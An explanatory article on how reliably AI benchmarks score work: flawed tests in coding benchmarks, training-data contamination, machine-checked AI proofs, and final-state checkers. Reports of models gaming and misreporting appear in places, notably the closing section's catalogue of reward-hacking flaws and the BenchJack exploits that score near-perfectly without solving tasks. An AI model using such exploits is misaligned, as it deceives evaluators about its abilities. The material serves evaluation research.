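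Whether a task requires something is often debatable. One DeepSWE task asks for a flag that shows whether a text window is "following" new lines, but doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false. All 30 agent solutions that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true, which is just as sensible. If the description doesn't state a requirement and most of the models miss it, TestJack treats the description as at fault and refutes no trial. This rule is reasonable but imperfect, since most models may make the same careless mistake.

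Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a few trials of each task and running the resulting witness tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, this method refuted 1,863 trials, compared with 1,265 for the full audit. The full audit had refuted only about half of those 1,863. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to vague task descriptions. If they are right, hundreds of these solutions could count as correct or incorrect depending on how one reads the task.

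Other evidence makes a high rate of false acceptances plausible. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By that rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and the models did not agree that another 37.3% were correct. However, two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one judged 10 wrong and the other 12, so the models may be somewhat too harsh.

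The same audit found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. In a sample of the original tasks, such tests affected 74% of those that a small model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A benchmark's hardest tasks may therefore be hard partly because their tests reject correct solutions.

Adding tests can cause new false rejections. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its developers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference solution. The corrected tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about a fifth.

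Repairing tests can correct both wrongful failures and wrongful passes. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, graded the same patches before and after repairing its tests. In one task, three patches that did what the issue asked failed the old tests but passed the new ones. In another, a patch passed the old tests but failed the new ones, which covered more of the cases in the task description.

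### What the two errors do to a score

A benchmark score depends on how often the agent is right and on how often the tests make each kind of error. Let *t* be the true rate, which is the share of attempts that are correct. Let *a* be the share of correct attempts that pass and *b* the share of incorrect attempts that pass. The observed pass rate *p* is then

*p* = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

The first term counts correct attempts that pass, and the second counts false acceptances. Perfect tests have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives *p* = *t*.

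Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and 50 are correct. If the tests accept 80% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work, then 40 correct attempts and 10 incorrect ones pass:

*p* = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The score is 50%, exactly the true rate, because the errors cancel out. But one in five passes and one in five failures are wrong, so the accurate total is little help to anyone who uses the passing code or trains a model on it.

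The errors cancel only at certain true rates. With the same tests, agents of different ability get these scores:

| True rate | Observed score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 74% | 3% |

The tests give the weak agent too high a score and the strong agent too low a score, so an 80-point gap in ability becomes a 48-point gap in the score. Even a perfect agent can't score above 80%. As agents improve, false rejections come to matter more than false acceptances, because agents make fewer incorrect attempts.

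If *a* and *b* are known, the formula can be turned round to give the true rate:

*t* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In practice they're hard to know, and they may differ between agents. An agent that makes obvious mistakes will have a lower *b* than one that makes subtle mistakes, even on the same tests. Two agents with the same true rate can therefore get different scores, and a better agent may rank below a worse one. Aggarwal and Hu calculated that if every patch that passed their loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified would change rank.

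In the formula, TestJack's 33.2% is *t* × *a*, the share of attempts that were correct and also passed, assuming TestJack found every false acceptance and made no mistakes. Yao and colleagues removed false acceptances but didn't look for correct work among the failures. If the benchmarks' tests accept all correct work, the true rate is 33.2%. If they accept 80% of it, the true rate is 33.2 / 0.8 = 41.5%. If they accept only 66%, it's about 50%, almost the same as the original score. Nobody has measured *a* for these trials, so 33.2% is better read as a lower estimate than as the corrected score.

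### How agents pass tests they shouldn't be able to pass

Agents sometimes meet requirements that nobody told them about. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score was 80.3%, while 27.4% of the tasks were broken by OpenAI's lower count. These add up to more than 100%, so the top agent must have passed at least 7.7% of the tasks, about 56, despite their being broken. Weak tests could explain about 30 of these. For the rest, the agent must have met requirements that were missing from the instructions or contradicted them.

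Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent that passes an overly strict test has guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or recalled it from training. (It may also have looked up the answer or interfered with the test run, which are different problems.) Inferring the detail is a legitimate skill, because good programmers follow a project's conventions, but recalling it is contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination because its tasks come from popular public projects whose code many developers train on.

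OpenAI found signs of recall in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the auditors had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a setting called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this setting had probably been introduced around Django 4.1, so it had information about the later version of the code it was supposed to write. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months.

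OpenAI then looked for contamination in models from three companies. GPT-5, which was given the answers, questioned each model for up to 15 turns, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short extract of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, described details of both the task and its solution. This proves that the models had seen those solutions, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

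An earlier test, by Jimenez and colleagues in 2023, was more reassuring. They compared scores on older and newer tasks, expecting a model that had memorised code to do better on the older ones. For most models they found little difference. Claude 2, for instance, solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones. But these models were weak, so, as with the early AutoAdvExBench scores, the result provided little evidence about later models.

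A remembered fix still works, just as a remembered attack does. But contamination raises *a*, the share of correct work that the tests accept, because a remembered reference solution passes even an unfair test. Suppose two agents can each write a correct fix for all of 100 tasks, and 16 of the tasks have tests that require some unstated detail. An agent that remembers those details scores 100, while one that has never seen the code and doesn't guess them scores 84. This difference comes only from what the agents saw in training, though it looks like a difference in skill.

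Repairing the instructions removes this advantage, since every agent then learns what the tests require. But an agent could still recall the whole solution, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public projects in SWE-Bench Pro V2 and their fixes are older than the models tested. To separate recall from inference, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that supplies `edit_only` from the issue alone can't have inferred it from the code.

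## Proof checkers and mathematical witnesses

A proof can establish a claim about every input, not just the ones a test tries, and a machine can still check the proof. But someone first has to write the claim in a formal language, and the machine can't check whether the formal version matches what they meant.

### What Lean does

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, together with software that checks them. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Its formal version spells out what "even" means:

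for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* = 2*k* for some whole number *k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole number *m*, then *a* + *b* = 2*n* for some whole number *n*

The proof supplies *n* = *k* + *m* and a short calculation:

*a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*)

Lean translates the statement and the proof into its internal language. Authors can write shortcuts such as "simplify this", which Lean expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. In this example, it confirms that the assumptions allow replacing *a* with 2*k* and *b* with 2*m*, that the distributive law (already proved in Lean) justifies the second equality, and that *k* + *m* is a whole number. If every step is legal and the last one gives exactly the stated theorem, the kernel accepts the proof. Otherwise it rejects the proof, though the theorem may still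 be true.

A language model can submit a hundred attempts, ninety-nine of them nonsense, and only a valid one will pass.

### What remains to be trusted

In December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space, keeps straight lines straight and stretches nothing by more than a fixed factor. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. The question was whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space of the standard kind has a closed invariant subspace (one that contains its own limit points) other than the origin alone and the whole space. Claude constructed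 an operator that has none. *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), reports that the paper is five pages long. A version of the proof written for the proof checker Lean passed its check.

A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. Kernels are small enough for people to read, and programmers have written several independently. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes running the proof through three kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. All three accepted it, so a false step could have got through only if they all shared a fault.

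A proof also rests on axioms, which it assumes without proof. Authors can add their own axioms, and a false one can make every statement provable. They can also use the command `sorry`, which makes Lean accept an unproved step. Software can detect both added axioms and uses of `sorry`. Go Check Yourself traced the 55,855 definitions and theorems behind the proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms and no use of `sorry`.

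No kernel can check that a formal statement means what its author intended. *Go Check Yourself* therefore expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that have lengths but not necessarily angles. If the formal statement had concerned some Banach space instead, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of a known result.

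### Proving the wrong theorem

A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal version omits "positive", it is false, and an AI system could refute it in one line with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Contradictory assumptions can instead make a statement provable whatever it concludes. Any claim about "every even number that is odd" can be proved, because no such number exists. In both cases the kernel would be correct to accept the proof, but the result would not show whether the intended theorem is true.

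In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, some with machine-checked files. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 such files (roughly 13%) did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. A reader who took "machine-checked" to cover the main theorem would have been misled in those cases, though the papers may still be correct.

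As a safeguard, Go Check Yourself restated the theorem using only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and had Lean confirm that the proof established the restatement. A reader then only has to understand a short statement in familiar terms and can leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel. This saves the most work when the proof is long. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted it.

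### A counterexample that needs only arithmetic

The operator in the invariant subspace problem is a counterexample, but verifying it requires a proof that rules out every possible subspace. The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much easier to check.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and compute as many outputs using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian matrix is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. If its determinant, a single number computed from the table, is not zero at a point, different inputs near that point give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two inputs share an output.

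In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog *What's new*, the mathematician Terence Tao gives a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, for which this fails. With *x*, *y* and *z* as inputs, the outputs are:

*F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

At (0, 0, −1/4) every term that contains *x* or *y* vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so:

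*F*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*F*₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs give the same output, so the map is not reversible. (A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives it too.)

It remains to check the determinant. When *x* = 0, the table is simple enough to work out by hand:

| | Change with *x* | Change with *y* | Change with *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F*₁ | 3*yz* + 7*y*³ | 8*y* | 1 |
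| *F*₂ | 3*z* + 12*y*² | 1 | 0 |
| *F*₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A 3 × 3 determinant adds or subtracts six products, each with one entry from every row and column. Here the only nonzero product is 2 × 1 × 1, and it has a minus sign, so the determinant is −2 whatever *y* and *z* are. For other values of *x*, the algebra is longer, but everything except −2 cancels. A computer algebra program can confirm this almost instantly.

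Finding the map was harder than checking it. The map uses three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with only 120 coefficients to adjust. The determinant could have had terms of degree up to 18, so about 1,300 of its coefficients had to be zero. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found such a map.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the example with Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Others published Lean versions on the day the example was announced. These checks guard against algebra mistakes, but a sceptical reader doesn't need them. The conjecture is still open for maps with two inputs and two outputs, because a counterexample in three dimensions doesn't settle that case.

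### "At least 32" and "exactly 32"

A witness can settle only one half of some questions. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. A solution in whole numbers or fractions is called a rational point, and (3, 5) is one because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line at (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which is also a rational point. Repeating such constructions gives infinitely many rational points, all derived from (3, 5). The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate infinite families like this one.

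Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29 in 2024. The research group Epoch AI then challenged AI to reach rank 30. As its *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* explains, a solver submits the five coefficients of a curve and the *x*-coordinates of 30 points. The checker reconstructs each *y*, confirms that it is a whole number or fraction, and checks that the points are independent. It rejects decimals because a rounded point might lie near the curve but not on it.

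Mathematicians can test whether points are independent by computing a number called the regulator, which is zero if the points depend on one another. For a curve of rank at least 31, the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives a regulator of about 5.5 × 10³⁹. Claude and two Anthropic researchers received credit for the first curves of rank at least 30 and 31, in August 2026. Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists a later record by Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. It gives the curve's equation, which has a 71-digit coefficient, and 32 points that anyone can substitute into it.

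The 32 points prove that the rank is at least 32, but they don't rule out a higher rank. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, the rank is exactly 32 if the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are both true. No one knows whether ranks have an upper limit across all curves. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that Li and others had searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. The rarity of such curves doesn't prove that rank 33 is impossible, just as a failed attack on a classifier doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

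### VP ≠ VNP

The permanent of a matrix uses the same products as its determinant but adds them all instead of subtracting some. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450. Large determinants can be computed quickly, but every known way to compute the permanent by adding and multiplying takes work that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

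Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no fast method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent of a matrix. This is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. A proof has to rule out every possible fast method of this kind.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with 324 Lean files totaling about 73,000 lines (Faisal, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, 2026). OpenAI's formal version has about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also points out that Lean can't detect a missing assumption or a changed definition in the theorem it is given.

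Anthropic's paper proves the result "over every field", where a field is any number system with the usual four operations. In some fields −1 equals 1, so adding and subtracting are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. A formal statement that the permanent is hard to compute in every field would therefore be false, and the theorem needs a different polynomial for those fields. Two separately written formalisations offer some protection against such an error, because both teams would have to make it. The formalisations don't settle P ≠ NP, because an ordinary computer can do more with the digits of a number than add and multiply.

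### Proofs about real software fixes

Mathematicians have studied the statements of famous conjectures for decades, while a software bug report often has a few sentences and perhaps a screenshot. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tried to replace tests with proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

One task concerns matplotlib, a program that draws charts. It cut off part of a histogram because it had calculated the chart's bounds from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires every point to lie within the bounding box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program could leave an enormous margin around the chart and still pass.

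An AI agent wrote these specifications with access to the accepted fix, the old code and the hidden tests. It also translated the fix into a language that a verifier could check. Ma and colleagues used three verifiers: Nagini, which works on a form of Python; Velvet, which is built on Lean; and Lean itself. Proving properties of all the code that a fix calls would be unmanageable, so the agent wrote axioms to describe the functions that the fix uses but doesn't change. Software then tested the axioms by running those functions on random and hand-picked inputs, but an axiom that passes such tests could still be false.

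A task entered the benchmark only if the translated fix passed the verifier and the old, faulty code failed it. The researchers also made small changes to the fix and required the verifier to reject most of the altered versions. They compared the translated fix with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs and had language models try to write wrong programs that would pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee can prove that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

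They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help.

| What the model received | What a pass required | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue and the code only | Tests | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with the model writing its own specification | Tests | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| The location of the fix | Tests | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| A verifier and the benchmark's specification | Tests | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
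| A verifier and the benchmark's specification | Tests, a proof, and a patch that matches the proved code | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

(The first and third rows are single runs, because no verifier was involved.)

So the model could write code and prove it correct, but it gained nothing when it had to decide for itself what to prove. In a separate experiment, it wrote specifications and matching code from the issue alone. Only 56% of the specifications passed an audit by three language models. The most common fault, found in 42.5%, was leaving out part of what the issue required. The proof could then be valid even though the omitted part of the program was wrong. When the model attempted whole tasks, 92% of its specifications failed the audit in cases where its patch failed the tests. Where the patch passed, 51% still failed the audit, so the model often fixed a bug without fully describing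 the fix.

The rise from 85% to about 95% is harder to interpret. The agent that wrote the benchmark's specifications made them strong enough to rule out code that would fail the hidden tests, so they may have included requirements that the issue didn't mention, as the repaired instructions did in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The model passed the tests most often, on 97.8% of the tasks, when it received the specification in structured English. The gain may therefore come more from better instructions than from formal proof.

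Ma and colleagues still see a large advantage for formal specifications. When they searched for inputs on which the patches written from the English version behaved differently from the reference solution, the pass rate for those patches fell to 80.0%. Requiring a proof lowered the pass rate for the formal versions by less than one percentage point on average. But the two checks aren't equally strict, because a patch can meet a specification and still differ from the reference solution.

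The same problem affects Ma and colleagues' finding about ordinary tests. Their search for differences reduced the unaided model's pass rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. They describe this drop as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is 26.8% of all tasks, or nearly 32% of the passing patches. Yao and colleagues counted only faults in behaviour that the task required, and they refuted 7.6% of passes on the same benchmark. They tested different agents, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the differences that Ma and colleagues found are probably harmless.

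Proofs also suit some code changes better than others. The researchers extended the method to 242 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the other 24 only renamed or moved code, so there was no change in the program's results to specify.

### Solving and understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but called solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would simplify and teach over many years. The medallists fear that a rush of AI solutions will leave nobody to do that work.

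In the search for high-rank curves, the checker confirmed the rank correctly, but a high rank turned out to be a poor sign of a useful new idea. Epoch AI had hoped that an AI system that reached rank 30 would do so through such an idea. The record curves instead came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006. Li found several new surfaces to apply it to, but Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, told Quanta Magazine that there was no hint of a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

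The best reply disputes the premise that understanding is the one primary goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. For mathematicians at the problem-solving end, a checked proof is the goal itself. Gowers, who is also a Fields medallist, thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians that their temperament is wrong.

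This seems right about individuals, but it doesn't remove the medallists' worry about what the profession as a whole will learn. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, so formally verified machine proofs simply add to what they can use. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

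People seem to understand some machine solutions better than others. Within a day of the Jacobian announcement, Tao posted an explanation of why three inputs share an output. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and a cubic with three different linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways. One step still lacked a geometric explanation that satisfied Tao, but anyone who knows enough algebra can follow the rest. In contrast, Novaknown reported at the end of November that nobody could explain why the 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis works.

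## Checking an environment's final state, and scores without the work

A program can check an agent's work by inspecting what the agent changed, such as a canceled order or a tidied spreadsheet. This final-state check suits many everyday tasks that people want agents to do, which produce neither a proof nor a patch and couldn't be written as theorems. But whoever writes the check needs a reliable way to read the state, and has to stop the agent from producing a state that looks right without doing the task.

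### Reading what the agent left behind

The checker may inspect files, database records, application settings or a secret string. In a customer-service test, for example, the agent might have to move a passenger to another flight. Afterwards, the checker compares the airline's database with a copy that shows the correct booking and passes the agent if the two match.

Computer security tests often use secret strings. The evaluator hides a string, called a flag, where an agent should be able to reach it only by breaking in, and the agent passes if it submits the flag. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models this way. Nobody can guess a long random string, so an agent that submits the flag must have obtained it, but it might have found it in a file that the evaluator forgot to delete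 instead of breaking in.

Desktop software is harder to inspect because each application stores its state differently. *OpenComputer* has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications. Each application has a checking program with an average of about 18 commands for reading or testing part of the application's state. Some commands query a browser's history database. Others read a saved file directly or get the contents of an open document from LibreOffice, an office suite. A typical task combines about seven checks.

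These commands can find mistakes that are barely visible on the screen. For example, if an agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, a screenshot will look nearly right.

Because the checks examine only the final state, they can also compare agents that work in different ways. On 343 tasks that suited both methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% with the mouse and keyboard and 67.2% with typed commands. Typing commands was faster, taking 141 seconds per task compared with 622.

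*OpenComputer* gives partial credit too. GPT-5.4 passed an average of 88.4% of the checks per task but completed only 68.3% of the tasks. The 88.4% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the checks would pass if the desktop were left untouched.

This approach does not work for every requirement. In the drawing program Draw.io, a checker can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to determine whether the arrow appears to join the boxes. The researchers excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because each had at least one requirement that no program could fully check.

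### Building a checker and repairing it

An AI agent wrote the checkers for *OpenComputer*. For each application, it listed the parts of the state that a program could inspect, chose a way to read each one and wrote the commands. It then tested them on the real software, using correct examples, incorrect examples and common problems such as a missing file.

Tests like these cover only the situations their author thought of, so the researchers added a second stage. A strong agent attempted about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application, and the researchers saved the desktop as the agent left it. A language model then judged from the record of the run which requirements the agent had met, while the checker judged the same requirements from the saved desktop. Where the two disagreed, the system worked out whether the agent or the checker was at fault. It could then change the checker's code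 or documentation, but not the task, the saved desktop or the expected outcome.

In one experiment, the two verdicts disagreed on 159 of 450 runs. The checker was at fault in 76 of these, or about one run in six overall, although the checkers involved had already passed their own tests. The system repaired 68 of the 76 within three attempts, 47 of them on the first. On a separate set of tasks that people had graded, the checkers' agreement with the human verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

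A language model's verdict is a questionable standard for these repairs, since the model judge in the same study agreed with people less often than the finished checkers did. Some of the judge's mistakes could have ended up in the checkers. The checkers' higher agreement with people suggests that the repairs did more good than harm, but comparing two verdicts can't reveal a mistake that both share.

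### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned their two kinds of validity into a list of questions for benchmark designers, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three rules for final-state checks:

1. Accept every state that a successful agent could produce.
2. Inspect what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed.
3. Require a state complex enough that a trivial action won't produce it.

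The second rule catches an agent that cancels the right order and deletes another customer's account along the way.

Applying the third rule would have revealed the problem with the impossible airline requests in the τ-bench benchmark. The agent should refuse such requests, like one to change an unchangeable ticket, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so the agent that returns nothing scores 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

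The database comparison was accurate in every case, but a crash leaves the database unchanged, just as a correct refusal does. One precaution is to run an agent that does nothing and publish its score next to the others, as the score for untouched pictures puts the AutoAdvExBench results in context. Only 6% of requests in τ-bench's retail tasks are impossible, so the problem is much smaller there.

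Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in outcome validity, seven had faults in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The faults could make scores too high or too low. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, used live websites, and 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser stopped working when those sites changed. One agent's score on that part of the benchmark was 28 percentage points too low.

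CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, erred in the other direction. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden information from the delay. The checker searched the database's log for the pause command, but the command could appear there without the database having run it, which made scores 32.5 points too high. The log entry was part of the environment's final state, but it was still a proxy for the attack. In another kind of attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but agents could get credit by contacting that server themselves. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents passed this check so consistently, and success rates fell by 10% after they closed the shortcut.

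### When models write the checkers

Checkers take a lot of work to write, so developers increasingly ask models to write them, sometimes to select training data for other models. Yin and colleagues tested how well this works. For each of 222 tasks, they gave 19 models the instructions and environment that a solver would get, but no reference solution, and asked them to write a checker.

The researchers then ran each checker on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all. The 1,566 valid solutions were one reference solution per task and 1,344 variants that met the requirements in another way. The 3,427 invalid solutions were 2,629 ordinary mistakes and 798 deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

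The models' checkers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. Every model did better at rejecting than at accepting. To combine the two rates, Yin and colleagues used

score = (% of valid solutions accepted) + (% of invalid solutions rejected) − 100

A checker that rejects everything gets 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, and a perfect one gets 100. The best model, GPT-6-astra, accepted 67.4% and rejected 94.6%, for a score of about 62. The weakest scored 10.6.

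Final-state checks were the hardest to write. Averaged over the models, checkers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when the task was to call the right functions with the right inputs, 40.2% when it was to change code, and 27.7% when they checked an agent's actions or the resulting state.

In the detailed records for nine models, checkers that rejected every solution they received accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's wrong rejections. In a separate batch of checkers by GPT-6-astra, about a third rejected everything, so the other two thirds must have rejected few valid solutions. Checkers that reject everything also make a model look good at catching cheats, because they reject every attack. On the final-state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers accepted none of the attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

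In one task, a bank customer wanted to close a credit-card account. The agent had to submit a card application and record the customer's reason for closing the account. GPT-6-astra's checker rejected any solution that used an operation outside its list of permitted ones. The bank's rules allow a read-only query of the customer's dispute history, but the list omitted it. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them all. In a retail task, a checker counted "office items" by looking for certain words and missed the headphones.

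The models could test their checkers before submitting them, but the tests often missed these faults. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers closely. For eight, the model had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule already allowed. For the other eight, it had never seen a valid solution pass. Models had a limit of 20 runs in the task's environment, and some used them all before they had finished testing. (The researchers picked these 16 to explain known failures, so an even split may not be typical.)

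Testing a checker on one correct solution shows whether it rejects everything. The developers of SWE-bench did this with their reference solutions, which is partly why the faults in its tests are subtler. To find such faults, Yin and colleagues recommend changing a detail of a correct solution that the task doesn't specify and confirming that the solution still passes.

Before grading the models' checkers, the researchers had to find out whether the benchmarks' own checkers were reliable. They started with 267 tasks and ran each existing checker on every solution more than once. They also broke one part of a checker at a time and confirmed that at least one verdict changed, because otherwise their solutions weren't testing that part.

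This audit removed 45 tasks, including all 37 that came from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of the 37, the program reading the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Testing software may skip a test when, say, a component it needs is missing, so a skipped test is no evidence that the work is correct. Another task passed a web page as safe when the browser had failed to start, and the last both passed and failed the same solution. The audit also removed three SWE-bench tasks, partly because an empty test report received full credit, and a patch that did nothing could pass.

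The audit doesn't show how much these faults changed any agent's published score, because Yin and colleagues made most of the solutions themselves. An agent that works honestly may seldom cause a test to be skipped, though one looking for a way to pass might do so deliberately.

### How to get a perfect score without solving anything

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws behind reported cases into eight classes.

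| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the checker share an environment, so the agent can change what the checker uses |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution on the machine or online |
| Submitted code runs in the checker | The checker executes material that the agent wrote |
| Persuadable judge | Text in the agent's answer can influence a model that does the grading |
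| Loose text matching | The right words are enough, whatever the agent did |
| Gaps in the scoring rules | Something easier than the task earns full credit |
| Untrustworthy evidence | The checker relies on test results or other reports that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need, such as unrestricted internet access |

A flaw may be harmless on its own. For example, internet access helps an agent cheat only if there is something useful online, such as published answers.

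Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search benchmarks for these flaws. It first works out how a benchmark is scored and where the checker handles material from the agent being tested. It then looks for flaws and writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without solving any task. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions that a model would have during a real test. If it gets a perfect score under these conditions, that proves the suspected flaw matters.

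BenchJack found working exploits for all ten benchmarks it examined. The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, and less than 90% on AgentBench, which combines several quite different kinds of task. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total, most of which affected either one task or the whole benchmark. The exploits mainly depended on flaws that affected the whole benchmark, especially poor isolation and untrustworthy evidence, because one such flaw can be used to exploit every task at once.

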